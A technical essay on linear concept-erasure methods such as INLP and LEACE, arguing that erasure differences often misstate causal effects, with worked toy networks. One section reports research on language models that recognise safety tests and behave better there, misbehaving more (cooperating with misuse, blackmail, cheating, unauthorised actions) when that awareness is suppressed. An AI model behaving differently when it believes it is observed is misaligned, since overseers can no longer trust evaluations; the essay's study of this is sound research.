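*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), which trains a linear classifier for the concept, removes the direction it uses, and repeats on what remains until no linear classifier beats guessing. For a two-valued concept, each round removes one dimension. In word vectors, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words from 100% to 49.3%. A small nonlinear network still reached 85%, so INLP had hidden the concept only from linear classifiers.

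When Jiang switched to INLP, some of the conclusions reversed. In one pretrained network, removing a single direction had lowered accuracy by 0.02%, but removing the full set eliminated almost all of the network's accuracy. Removing random sets of the same size lowered the pretrained networks' accuracy by less than 3%. This control is needed because deleting enough arbitrary directions will damage any network.

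INLP can also supply directions for flipping. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) studied sentences such as "The skater the officers love ___ happy", in which the missing verb should agree with "skater". They took eight INLP directions, each from a classifier that predicts whether a word is inside the relative clause ("the officers love"). They then set the blank's activation along these directions so that all eight classifiers gave the same answer, either "inside" or "outside". They also multiplied each component by 4, which put a flipped component four times as far past the boundary as reflection alone would. Every layer of the language model BERT encoded the clause boundary, but only edits to the middle layers shifted the choice between "is" and "are" in the way grammar predicts.

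### LEACE

INLP finds its directions by trial and error, whereas *least-squares concept erasure* (*LEACE*, 2023) calculates the edit in one step. It uses a theorem that if the average activation is the same for every value of the concept, no linear classifier can predict the concept better than a constant guess, and the converse also holds.

One half of the proof relies on the convexity of the usual loss functions for training classifiers. Convexity means that a linear classifier's average loss is at least what it would be if we replaced every activation with the average of its class. If the class averages coincide, all these replacements are identical, so no linear classifier can do better than one that ignores its input. Conversely, if the averages differ, a classifier that ignores its input can lower its loss by giving a small weight to the direction in which they differ.

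The theorem applies to loss, but not necessarily to accuracy. Suppose red bars produce the value −1 nine times in ten and 9 otherwise, and green bars produce 1 nine times in ten and −9 otherwise. Both colors average 0, so a linear classifier trained with a convex loss can't lower its loss by using the value. Yet the rule "negative means red" is right 90% of the time.

Many edits make the class averages equal. LEACE is the one that moves the activations least, in mean squared distance:

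r(a) = a − W⁺ P W (a − μ)

Here μ is the overall average activation. The matrix W *whitens* the activations, meaning it rescales them so that they vary equally in all directions and have no correlations. P projects onto the directions that correlate with the concept after whitening, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. The formula thus subtracts the part of a that correlates with the concept.

For a two-valued concept, the formula reduces to something close to a − λv. Let δ be the difference between the two class averages and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations, assumed invertible. Then

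r(a) = a − λδ, with λ = δᵀΣ⁻¹(a − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

LEACE moves the activation along δ, but uses a different vector, Σ⁻¹δ, to calculate how far. To see why this helps, suppose one neuron carries colour plus brightness, c + m, and a second carries only brightness, m. Colour c is equally likely to be 1 (green) or −1 (red), and brightness varies around zero independently of colour. The best probe for colour subtracts the second neuron from the first, so v = (1, −1).

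| Edit | Result for the activation (c + m, m) |
|---|---|
| Erase along the probe direction (1, −1) | (m + c/2, m + c/2) |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) |
| Erase along the difference of the class averages, (1, 0) | (0, m) |
| LEACE | (m, m) |

Erasing along the probe direction stops the old probe from detecting colour but spreads colour to the second neuron, which had none before. INLP detects the remaining colour and removes it in the second round, along with all the brightness. The third edit removes the brightness from the first neuron. LEACE removes only the colour, because it uses the second neuron to calculate how much of the first neuron's activation is brightness.

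*LEACE* repeats an earlier experiment that erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from BERT. INLP deleted 360 dimensions and still left a linear trace, whereas LEACE needed to delete only 17. BERT's performance dropped most at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE, so the two methods also lead to different conclusions about where the concept matters.

Because LEACE does so little damage, an analyst can apply it at every layer, refitting it each time on the activations produced by the previous edits. The paper calls this *concept scrubbing*. Before scrubbing, LLaMA 7B needed 0.69 bits to encode each byte of text. Erasing random directions left this figure unchanged, while scrubbing parts of speech with LEACE raised it to 1.73. An older eraser that ignores correlations between neurons raised it to 3.24, which is worse than a model that predicts words only from how common they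 are. Both erasers remove every linear trace of the concept, so the older one presumably does worse because it also destroys other information.

Later erasers build on LEACE. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) also requires the edit to leave the activations' covariance with a chosen task unchanged, and *MANCE* (2026) applies a further erasure step to activations that LEACE has already edited. Erasing nonlinear traces of a concept is much harder, and *LEACE* conjectures that it can't be done in general without wrecking the activation, except with detailed knowledge of how the data arose.

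### Erasure as a measure of importance today

Researchers continue to score concepts by erasing them. Toker and colleagues define the effect of a medical symptom under LEACE as the prediction on the original activation minus the prediction on the erased one. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, ask why a network prefers one label to another, for example "beagle" to "English foxhound". They write each activation as a sum of ten automatically extracted concepts and apply integrated gradients to the gap between the two labels' scores, using a baseline with no concepts. To check the ranking, they remove concepts from the original activation by subtracting its component along each concept's direction, which gives the erased activation with b = 0. Across 202 pairs of labels, removing the top-ranked concepts changed the gap more than removing random ones.

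Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, look for the smallest sets of concepts whose joint erasure changes the label. The results depend heavily on the eraser. For one network's correctly classified cars, the same search procedure found about 1,600 such sets per image with an eraser that makes the activation perpendicular to the unwanted concept vectors, and about 170 with LEACE. Part of the gap may be because the searches had a time limit and LEACE is slow to recompute for every combination of concepts.

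Recent studies use more careful controls. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, suppress the neurons associated with a concept and subtract the average loss of accuracy on other concepts from the loss on the target. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removes a direction linked to language models backing down from their answers. It removes the direction at every layer so that no later layer can restore it. As a control, it also removes a direction that had failed an earlier validation test. If removing this second direction also changed the behaviour, the edit would be disturbing the model in some general way. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares LEACE with random erasures of matched strength in BERT. Erasing negation at layer 6 cut accuracy on a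 reasoning task from 59% to 45.7%, but erasing it at some other layers improved performance.

Authors disagree about what to call the resulting numbers. *LEACE* describes them as the causal effect of part of speech on a language model. *Drop the Details, Get the Gist* (2026) scores concepts in videos by setting their values to zero. It describes each score as the effect of masking one concept while holding the others fixed, not as a strict causal attribution.

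## Why the erasure difference is not the causal effect

Whether an erasure difference deserves the name "causal effect" depends on where the edit puts the activation. For an input x with activation a, let a′ be the edited activation and x′ the counterfactual input. With both numbers written as original minus altered, they are:

- Erasure difference: h(a) − h(a′)
- Effect of the concept on this input: h(a) − h(f(x′))

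The first term is the same in both, so the erasure difference misses the effect by exactly h(f(x′)) − h(a′). The two numbers could agree by luck, for instance if h is flat in that region. They are certain to agree only if:

1. the edit changes this concept and nothing else,
2. the edited activation is the one the counterfactual input would produce, and
3. the rest of the network treats the edited activation as it treats natural ones.

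If a′ matched f(x′) perfectly, the other two conditions would also hold. But edits are never perfect, so an analyst has to check separately whether the error changes other concepts and whether it changes h's output disproportionately. A probe can't be used to check any of these conditions, because its boundary carries no information about how images arise or how h responds to an activation that no image produces.

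### A network with two neurons

In a small version of BARS, let c be the colour of a bar (+1 for green, −1 for red) and d its orientation (+1 for vertical, −1 for horizontal), with both values of each equally common. In 90% of the images c = d, so most green bars are vertical. The layer stores the two properties in separate neurons, a = (c, d), and the network's probability for "vertical" is σ(2d), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which does not depend on colour. Redrawing a green vertical bar in red changes the activation from (1, 1) to (−1, 1) but leaves the probability at 0.88, so the effect of colour is zero.

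An analyst who doesn't know this might take the concept direction from the class averages. Green bars average (1, 0.8) and red bars average (−1, −0.8), so v = (1, 0.8) and b = 0. The activation (1, 1) then scores 1.8, and |v|² is 1.64.

| What happens to a green vertical bar, (1, 1) | New activation | Drop in probability of "vertical" |
|---|---|---|
| Erase along (1, 0.8) | (−0.10, 0.12) | 0.32 |
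| Flip along (1, 0.8) | (−1.20, −0.76) | 0.70 |
| LEACE | (0, 0.20) | 0.28 |
| Redraw the bar in red | (−1, 1) | 0 |

Every bar produces one of four activations, (±1, ±1), and none of the three edits produces any of these. The flip moves the orientation neuron most of the way to "horizontal", which is why the probability falls so far. It estimates the causal effect even less accurately than the naive comparison of green bars with red ones, which gives a conditional difference of 0.61.

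The erasure difference also depends on the units in which the layer stores colour, even though changing those units leaves the network's output the same for every image. Suppose the first neuron holds 10c instead of c, and h is unchanged because it doesn't use that neuron. The same procedure then gives an erasure difference of 0.28. If the neuron holds c/10, the difference is 0.38.

*LEACE* proves that the same edit is the smallest whether we measure distance in the original units or in rescaled ones, so the method gives 0.28 in all three cases, but the causal effect is 0. Because orientation predicts colour, LEACE has to remove what d reveals about c, which it does by subtracting 0.8c from the second neuron. This moves a green horizontal bar from (1, −1) to (0, −1.8), a more extreme value for "horizontal" than any real bar has.

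I would not call this a fault in LEACE, which does what its theorem promises.

When something else in the activation predicts colour, removing all information about colour means changing that too, so the erasure cannot change only colour.

Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, give a starker example with verbs. In an imaginary language sample, "walk" appears only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. One axis of the activation stores number and the other stores the verb. Erasing the number axis is the right edit, but all 0.88 bits of information about number remain because number can still be inferred from the verb. Removing that information completely requires erasing both axes, which also removes the verb. Guerner and colleagues therefore judge an edit under an artificial distribution in which the two components vary independently. This identifies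 the correct axis but uses activations that the model would never otherwise produce, so improving the score on the first condition can worsen the score on the second.

The case for erasing all information rests on an argument in the introduction to *LEACE* that a model can use a concept only if its outputs carry information about that concept. The two-neuron network ignores colour, but its outputs carry plenty of information about colour because orientation does. The argument also fails in the other direction, because a model can use a concept even when its output carries no information about that concept alone. If colour and orientation are independent and the prediction is σ(2cd), the output carries no information about colour alone, but recolouring any bar reverses the prediction.

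### The right direction, and what remains wrong

If v is instead (1, 0), the direction in which only colour changes, the flip takes (1, 1) to (−1, 1), the activation of the redrawn bar. Erasure gives (0, 1). Since this network's output does not depend on the first neuron, the erasure difference is zero, which is also correct.

This direction is easy to find here because the first neuron stores colour without noise, so a least-squares probe puts all its weight on that neuron. If we add noise of variance 0.45 to the first neuron, the best least-squares probe for colour gives both neurons equal weight. With a variance of 1, it gives the orientation neuron more than twice the weight of the colour neuron. A step along such a direction changes more than the concept, as with the car probe that partly detects bicycles.

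Even with a perfect direction, erasure can give the wrong effect because it moves colour to the midpoint between red and green instead of to the other colour. Suppose the network reads only colour, so that its prediction is σ(2c). Redrawing a green bar in red lowers the output from 0.88 to 0.12, an effect of 0.76, and the flip gives the same value. Erasure sets c to 0, where the output is 0.5, and so gives a difference of 0.38. No bar has colour 0, and the probe being undecided there is different from colour being absent.

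The same goes for concepts that can be absent. A medical note that doesn't mention a symptom is normally well on the negative side of the probe's boundary rather than on it. Doubling the erasure difference doesn't reliably give the causal effect either. It works for σ(2c) because the curve is symmetric about zero, but for σ(2c + 2) the erasure difference is 0.10 and the effect is 0.48.

The third condition can fail on its own as well. Let the prediction be

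σ(2d − 10 · ReLU(0.5 − |c|))

For every real bar, |c| is 1, so the added term is zero, the output is still σ(2d), and colour still has no effect. But erasure along (1, 0) moves the activation to (0, 1), where the added term is −5 and the output drops to 0.05. The erasure difference is 0.83. Training would never remove the extra term, because it doesn't change the loss on any image. The example is contrived, and experiments would have to show how far real networks behave this way. But it shows that two networks that agree on every possible input, and so have the same causal effects, can have very different erasure differences.

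### Why a better edit is not enough

A better eraser would not solve these problems in general, because the activations don't determine the causal effect. Suppose the first neuron responds to cars and the second to dark patches on the road, with the same 90% agreement as before, and the prediction is again σ(2d).

In one city, the patches are old oil stains, which are common on streets where people park. Removing a car leaves the stain, so the effect of cars on the prediction is zero. In another city, the patches are mostly the cars' shadows. There, setting "car" to present produces a patch 90% of the time, setting it to absent produces one 10% of the time, and the effect is 0.61. The labels, activations and h are identical in the two cities, so any method that uses only these must return the same number for both and be wrong about at least one.

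The cities differ in their generating process g, which the analyst has to learn about from another source. Schrouff and colleagues list confounding among the limits of their own method and suggest careful inspection of the training set or a causal approach. They add that replacing TCAV's slopes with their integrated score does not affect this limit.

Unlike the causal effect, the erasure difference also depends on the layer where the concept is erased, and its value often varies between layers, as it did in BERT. The causal effect, F(x) − F(x′), involves no choice of layer, so each input has one effect for a given network and generating process.

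### Conditions for agreement

Agreement is possible, and a little algebra gives a case where it is exact. Suppose the layer stores a two-valued concept c = ±1 by adding a fixed vector to everything else:

f(x) = c · u + r

Here r depends on the rest of the input and stays the same when the concept changes, so the counterfactual activation is a − 2cu. Flipping the activation along v produces this counterfactual for every input if v is parallel to u and v · r + b = 0, so that r does not affect the probe's score. The probe's direction then matches the concept's, and nothing else varies along it.

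Balanced data help meet the first requirement. If r is independent of c, the difference between the class averages is exactly 2u. This is consistent with the two methods agreeing on balanced BARS images.

Balanced data doesn't guarantee the second requirement. In the earlier example of a neuron that carries colour plus brightness, the activation is (c + m, m), and u is (1, 0). Reflection along u reverses the brightness in that neuron along with the colour, giving (−c − m, m), whereas the recoloured bar would produce (−c + m, m). Moving the activation by the difference between the class averages gives the recoloured bar's activation. So with balanced data and additive storage, a fixed step imitates the counterfactual better than a reflection does.

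Additive storage is a strong assumption. A neuron that fires only for green vertical bars violates it, because recolouring a bar changes that neuron's activation only if the bar is vertical, so no single step fits both vertical and horizontal bars.

When the match is only approximate, the size of the error has a simple bound:

|error| ≤ L · |a′ − f(x′)|

where L is the steepest slope of h on the line between the two activations. Computing the bound requires f(x′), and an analyst who has x′ can run the network on it and skip the erasure. Still, a small set of genuine counterfactual pairs could show whether an eraser is accurate enough to use on the remaining inputs.

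### Erasure as an intervention on the network

Defenders of erasure can fairly reply that erasure is an intervention. The analyst sets the activation to a′ and runs h rather than inferring anything from a correlation, so confounding in the data can't bias the result. In Pearl's notation, the erasure difference is exactly the effect of do(A = a′), where A is the layer's activation. On this view, the mistake is to expect an experiment on neurons to measure the effect of bars.

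*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2021) used INLP to remove properties such as part of speech from BERT's representations and recorded how its word predictions changed. A probe's accuracy on a property was a poor guide to how much removing that property changed the predictions. Generated counterfactual inputs wouldn't reveal this for a given layer.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, test a more specific claim, that a network implements a particular simple algorithm. They copy part of an activation from a run on one input into a run on another and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. In the two-neuron network, this would mean replacing the colour neuron's value for a green bar with its value for a red one. The copied value comes from a real input, which avoids the midpoint problem, but the combination of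 copied and original parts may still be one that no input produces.

Erasure experiments can show whether the later layers depend on the information a direction carries, and at which layers they do. They also give the right number for anyone who plans to deploy the network with the eraser installed. In that case h will receive the edited activation, so it doesn't matter whether any image could have produced it.

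In the two-neuron network, moving the activation along (1, 0.8) lowers the output by 0.32, but it is wrong to attribute that drop to colour. Even for the correct axis, Guerner and colleagues remark in a footnote that one probably shouldn't call it the causal subspace. An analyst can't always set a concept that a linear eraser can remove. They found evidence that a single direction can control whether two language models produce singular or plural verbs, but the same approach failed for grammatical gender in French.

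An erasure difference of zero also doesn't show that the concept has no causal effect. In Jiang's example of a duplicated value, erasing the copy that h doesn't use doesn't change the prediction, although changing the value in the input would change it completely.

### Suppressing a model's representation of being tested

Developers of language models now use this kind of edit in safety testing, where the difference between the two quantities matters in practice. They place a model in staged situations that give it a chance to deceive or to help with something harmful. If the model's activations distinguish such tests from real use, a model that behaves well in the tests may not behave well in real use. So researchers find a direction v for "this is a test", subtract it at many positions in a text while the model runs (again a − λv), and check whether the model behaves worse.

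The forum essay *Balancing rigor and utility* recounts a case from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of one set of tests, and in 8% after researchers subtracted the direction. The essay calls 8% the more realistic rate.

Anthropic repeated the exercise with Claude Opus 4.6, in audits of general conduct and tests of deception and sycophancy. It also gave the edited model a biology exam, a sensible check on whether the edit damages the model's abilities. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's summary that suppression modestly increased some forms of misbehaviour. For Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, *System Card*, April 2026), the outside summary *Evaluation Awareness* reports more cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions, but little change in deception or power-seeking. In June, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5's activations largely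 distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

A rise from 0% to 8% means that the clean score depended on something the edit removed, so a developer should trust that score less. But concluding that 8% is the realistic rate requires all three conditions to hold.

Researchers usually derive the test-awareness direction by contrasting text that looks like a test with text that looks like real use, but such texts also differ in how artificial, dramatic or harmful they are. If one of those properties drives the behaviour, suppressing the direction can increase it even when test-awareness has no effect, just as erasing colour produced 0.32. gentic.news reports that in a replication by the UK AI Security Institute on the open-weight model GLM-5, directions for unrelated subjects, such as the placement of things on shelves, changed the rate of blackmail as much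 as directions for test-awareness did.

Subtracting one direction from the activations does not make a staged scenario match real use. The scenario still has an invented company and contrived temptations, and real work would change the activations in many other ways. If the edit stops at the midpoint, it imitates a model with no information on whether the situation is real, whereas an ordinary user's request usually looks real. Edits can also make a model less competent, which may raise or lower misbehaviour for reasons unrelated to tests. A fair control would be an unrelated edit that reduces the model's performance by the same amount.

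The direction of the effect also varies across models. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that strengthening test-awareness made models carry out more harmful tasks when the tasks were hypothetical. On tasks from real data the results were mixed, and weakening test-awareness doubled the rate at which Qwen3 carried them out. A small effect may mean that test-awareness matters little, or only that the edit did little to change it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes separated test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models, but how well a model encoded the distinction didn't predict how strongly its outputs reflected it. The larger Olmo models also responded much less to steering than the smaller ones.

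Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, checked the method against a known answer. They trained a model to write type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often in tests than in deployment, then suppressed test-awareness using a direction taken from the model before that training. The edited model then behaved in tests as it did in deployment. This is the best evidence that suppression can recover deployment behaviour, but the case is favourable because the researchers built in the difference and it concerned one narrow habit. Misconduct that arises in ordinary training may depend on many cues at once.

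More recent reports rely heavily on reading activations. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a tool that translates activations into sentences. In some transcripts, the tool indicated that the model represented the situation as a test, and the model behaved well. In others, the readout was similar but the model took an unauthorised action. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that for Mythos 5.2 the company found test-awareness linked to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, but gave almost no estimate of how much it changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Even an accurate readout does not show what the model would have done if it had not represented the situation as a test.

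Researchers can also change the input. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a coding task that offered a chance to cheat, and added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. Every activation in this experiment comes from a prompt the model read, so we know that an input can produce it. But the line may do more than announce a test, since the mention of "behaviour" could itself encourage caution. Both versions of the task are also tests, so 34% isn't the rate of cheating in real use.

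## Does the edit change only the concept?

An edit can fail to isolate a concept by leaving part of it behind or by damaging something else. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) calls an edit *complete* if it fully removes or replaces the concept, and *selective* if it leaves every other property as it was. Both failures distort the erasure difference, because an incomplete edit can make a concept the network uses look unimportant, and an unselective edit can make a concept the network ignores look important.

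### Why probes pick up other features

When features are correlated, a probe for one can often become more accurate by also using the others. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can use these other features even when the concept's own features already give 100% accuracy.

Their theorem assumes a layer in which the concept should be easy to isolate. Some neurons hold only the concept, the others hold only features for the network's task, and the concept neurons separate the two concept values perfectly. The analyst trains a linear probe to have the widest possible *margin*, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest activation. (Ordinary logistic training approaches the same probe if it runs long enough on separable data.) Only the activations nearest the boundary limit the margin. If the task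 neurons also separate the concept values among those few activations, giving the task neurons a small weight tilts the boundary and moves it farther from all of them. The other activations are far enough away that they still don't limit the margin, so the widest-margin probe always gives the task neurons some weight.

For example, suppose a layer stores colour in its first neuron and orientation in its second:

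| Bar | Activation | After erasure along (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Green, vertical | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Green, horizontal | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| Red, horizontal | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Red, vertical | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |

The sign of the first neuron always gives the colour, and a probe that uses only this neuron has a margin of 1. A probe with v = (1, 1) has a margin of 1.41, the widest possible. Erasing along that direction makes the orientation neuron depend on colour. Before the edit, its value is 1 for both vertical bars. Afterwards, it is 0 for the green bar and 2 for the red one. The output of a network that uses only the orientation neuron therefore doesn't depend on colour before the edit but does afterwards.

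Kumar and colleagues prove that the first round of INLP causes this kind of damage and that later rounds can't undo it. Every further round shrinks the activations, and enough rounds can reduce them to zero.

They then tested INLP on language classifiers, where the theorem's assumptions need not hold. To get a classifier that didn't use the concept, they trained it only on examples with the same concept value. A selective eraser should barely affect such a classifier. They kept the classifier frozen and fitted INLP on data in which the concept and the task label were correlated. One task was to decide whether a sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" and "never". INLP reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance at every level of correlation except zero. On two collections of tweets, where the concepts were the author's gender and race,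 fitting INLP on correlated data brought accuracy below 60%.

Stopping INLP early caused a different problem by making the model more sensitive to the concept. In an artificial dataset, the task was to detect number words and the concept was sentence length, which the researchers could change in the text. When the task and concept labels agreed in 80% of examples, accuracy began to drop after about seven rounds of INLP. By then, changing a sentence's length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the edit.

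Amnesic probing treats a drop in performance after INLP as evidence that the network used the concept. But performance also dropped in these classifiers, which hadn't used the concept, so the inference is unreliable whenever the concept and the task are correlated.

### Two erasers, two answers

The choice of eraser can also change the conclusion. The part-of-speech experiment described earlier was a rerun of amnesic probing. BERT's performance fell most at layer 6 with INLP but at layer 11 with LEACE, which changed performance only mildly up to layer 8. *LEACE* concludes that the causal effect of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11. It discounts the INLP result because INLP deletes so many dimensions that the damage is hard to attribute to the concept.

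The objection to INLP is fair. The experiment's control was a random projection that removes 18 dimensions, which is close to the 17 that LEACE removes but far fewer than the 360 that INLP removes. Without a random projection that removes about 360 dimensions, we can't tell how much of the drop at layer 6 comes from losing part-of-speech information.

The case for layer 11 is weaker than it looks because LEACE removes only linear traces. If the middle layers also store part of speech nonlinearly, later layers can still use it, and the drop there would be small because the edit was incomplete, not because the concept doesn't matter.

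### Measuring both properties

Canby and colleagues scored six editing methods on both properties. They gave BERT sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb must agree with "boy". The edits targeted the subject's number (singular or plural) and were supposed to leave the number of the distracting noun, "keys", unchanged.

They trained separate *validation probes* to judge the edits, using other sentences, in which the two numbers were uncorrelated. They left the natural correlation in the data for the probes that guided the edits, since an analyst often can't remove it. The scores are:

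- Completeness of a replacement: 1 − δ(P, P*)
- Completeness of a removal: 1 − δ(P, P*) · k/(k − 1)
- Selectivity: 1 − δ(Q, Q₀)/m

P is the validation probe's probability distribution over the k values of the target concept after the edit, and P* is the ideal distribution. For a replacement, P* gives the new value a probability of 1, and for a removal, it gives all k values equal probability. Q₀ and Q are the distributions for the other property before and after the edit, and m is the largest possible distance between them. The distance δ between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. If the probe still gives "singular" a probability of 85% after a removal, δ is 0.35 and completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.30.

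*Reliability* is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so an edit that does nothing scores zero even though it is perfectly selective. The table shows the results for BERT's last layer, with each method at the strength that maximizes its reliability.

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear replacement | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
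| FGSM | Nonlinear replacement | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear replacement | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear replacement | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep, the method from the relative-clause study described earlier, pushes an activation to the chosen side of every INLP classifier. The nonlinear methods adjust the activation until a small neural network classifies it as having the other value. RLACE finds the directions to remove by training against an opposing classifier.

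With every method, stronger edits were generally more complete but less selective. The nonlinear replacements were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12, while the removals were the least reliable in nearly every layer. This pattern suggests that BERT stores number less linearly in its earlier layers, which adds to the doubt about LEACE's small effects there.

INLP and AlterRep are the most directly comparable methods because they use the same classifiers. AlterRep, which replaces the concept, is three times as complete as INLP, which removes it, but slightly less selective. Replacing the concept therefore doesn't answer the objection of Kumar and colleagues, who worry mainly about damage to other features.

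Part of the gap in completeness may come from the measurement. As Canby and colleagues point out, an English noun such as "boy" is either singular or plural, so no sentence produces an activation without number, and the validation probes were never trained on one. Their output on such an activation could be far from 50/50 even if no information about number remained. Replacement is easier to score well on, because most probes will assign the new number to an activation pushed far past the boundary. AlterRep's perfect score means that the probe classified the edited activations as having the new number, but they may still differ from the activations of the reworded sentences. The edits did affect BERT's behaviour as expected, since its original accuracy was 98.6% and at most strengths AlterRep made it prefer the wrong verb form almost every time.

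The study covers one small model, one task and one non-target property, and it doesn't test LEACE. Guerner and colleagues tested LEACE with their own measure, which uses the artificial distribution described earlier, and also found that the method preserved other information better than it removed the target concept. In GPT-2 Large, LEACE removed 78% of the information about verb number and kept essentially all the other information about the next word. In a French model, it removed 57% of the information about grammatical gender and kept 95% of the other information. Across all their concepts and models, it removed an average of 64% of the information about the target concept.

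### Naming what to keep

CausaLM, the method of Feder and colleagues, lets the analyst specify which other concepts an edit should preserve. Instead of editing activations, they continue BERT's training with two added tasks, one for the *treated concept* (the one to forget) and one for a *control concept* (one to keep). BERT's weights change so as to reduce

L = L_text + L_control − λ · L_treated

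where L_text is the loss on BERT's original training tasks and λ sets the strength of forgetting. The minus sign applies only to BERT. The classifier for the treated concept keeps learning to predict it, while BERT's weights change in the direction that makes this harder.

For example, if the goal is to measure how adjectives affect a sentiment classifier, the treated task is to guess whether a hidden word is an adjective, and the control task is to label the parts of speech of all the other words. The estimated effect is the difference between the class probabilities with the original representation and with the new one, summed over classes and averaged over test texts. Feder and colleagues also check that the new representation has lost the treated concept and kept the control concept. These checks correspond to completeness and selectivity and don't need counterfactual texts.

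The method relies on strong assumptions. The analyst needs a causal graph that names the confounders, and labels for each one. The analyst must also be able to change the treated concept on its own. This fails for topics, one of the concepts studied, because a text's topic shares add up to one, so less of one topic means more of the others. Finally, the extra training must not alter anything else that matters. But it changes weights throughout BERT, and the sentiment classifier is trained afterwards, so the comparison is between two different models. A third model with the same extra training but no forgetting term would be a useful control.

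Feder and colleagues report that INLP, which has no control concepts, tends to overestimate effects, as the experiments on unselective erasure suggest it would. However, adversarial forgetting also caused problems in experiments by Kumar and colleagues, where it made a classifier start using a concept it had ignored. They trained the forgetting and the task together, so their result may not apply to CausaLM, which finishes the forgetting before the classifier's training starts.

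### Could a better eraser close the gap?

An edit that removes only the concept leaves it detectable through any correlated feature, as the "walk" and "go" example showed, so an ideal edit would fail the usual test.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that the conflict is general. Let W be the task label and Z the concept, both two-valued. Suppose an eraser succeeds within each task label, so that the average edited activation is m₁ when W = 1 and m₀ when W = 0, whatever the value of Z. The averages for the two concept values then differ by

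E[a′ | Z = 1] − E[a′ | Z = 0] = β · (m₁ − m₀)

where β = P(W = 1 | Z = 1) − P(W = 1 | Z = 0). LEACE makes the left-hand side zero. The right-hand side is zero only if β = 0, so that the concept and the task are uncorrelated, or if m₁ = m₀, so that no linear trace of the task survives. In the 90/10 version of BARS, β is 0.8.

An eraser that hides colour from every linear probe must therefore either remove the linear information about orientation or leave colour detectable among bars of the same orientation. In the two-neuron network of the previous section, LEACE leaves colour detectable. After erasure, the orientation neuron's activation is 0.2 for a green vertical bar and 1.8 for a red one.

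He and colleagues propose a variant, TC-LEACE, that equalises the averages within each task label instead. In the two-neuron network it changes only the colour neuron, so the erasure difference is correctly zero. They developed it for privacy and tested it on chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat that condition. TC-LEACE recovered most of the diagnostic performance lost with LEACE. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the tube was still detectable after either method, to a similar degree.

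When used for explanation, TC-LEACE has the same weakness as adjusting for confounders, because the analyst needs labels for whatever is correlated with the concept. It also holds the correlated feature fixed, which is wrong if the concept causes that feature. In the city where the dark patches on the road are mostly the cars' shadows, erasing "car" separately for pictures with and without patches would give an effect of zero, although the true effect is 0.61.

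*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* offers another option, a covariance-preserving eraser. In one test, language models completed sentences about people in various professions, and the eraser was meant to remove gender stereotypes (plumbers are men) but keep facts (a waitress is a woman). For each score, the table shows the factor by which a one-unit increase multiplied the odds of "he" over "she". A factor of 1 means the score had no influence.

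| Model and edit | Stereotype | Fact |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, unedited | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| with LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| with the covariance-preserving eraser | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B, unedited | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| with LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| with the covariance-preserving eraser | 0.82 | 13.43 |

The new eraser keeps more of the factual influence than LEACE, but in Llama 2 it raises that influence well above the original level. Evidently, preserving a covariance doesn't always preserve behaviour. The paper also proves that a linear classifier retrained without regularisation makes the same predictions after either eraser, so the new method rearranges the information that LEACE leaves but doesn't keep any more of it.

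In the two-neuron network, the covariance-preserving eraser gives an erasure difference of 0.13 for a green vertical bar, which is closer to the true value of zero than LEACE's 0.28. But it moves a green horizontal bar from (1, −1) to (−4, −5), far from any real bar. This is an extreme case because an eraser has few options in two dimensions, though the paper also reports that the method sometimes fails in a model's middle layers.

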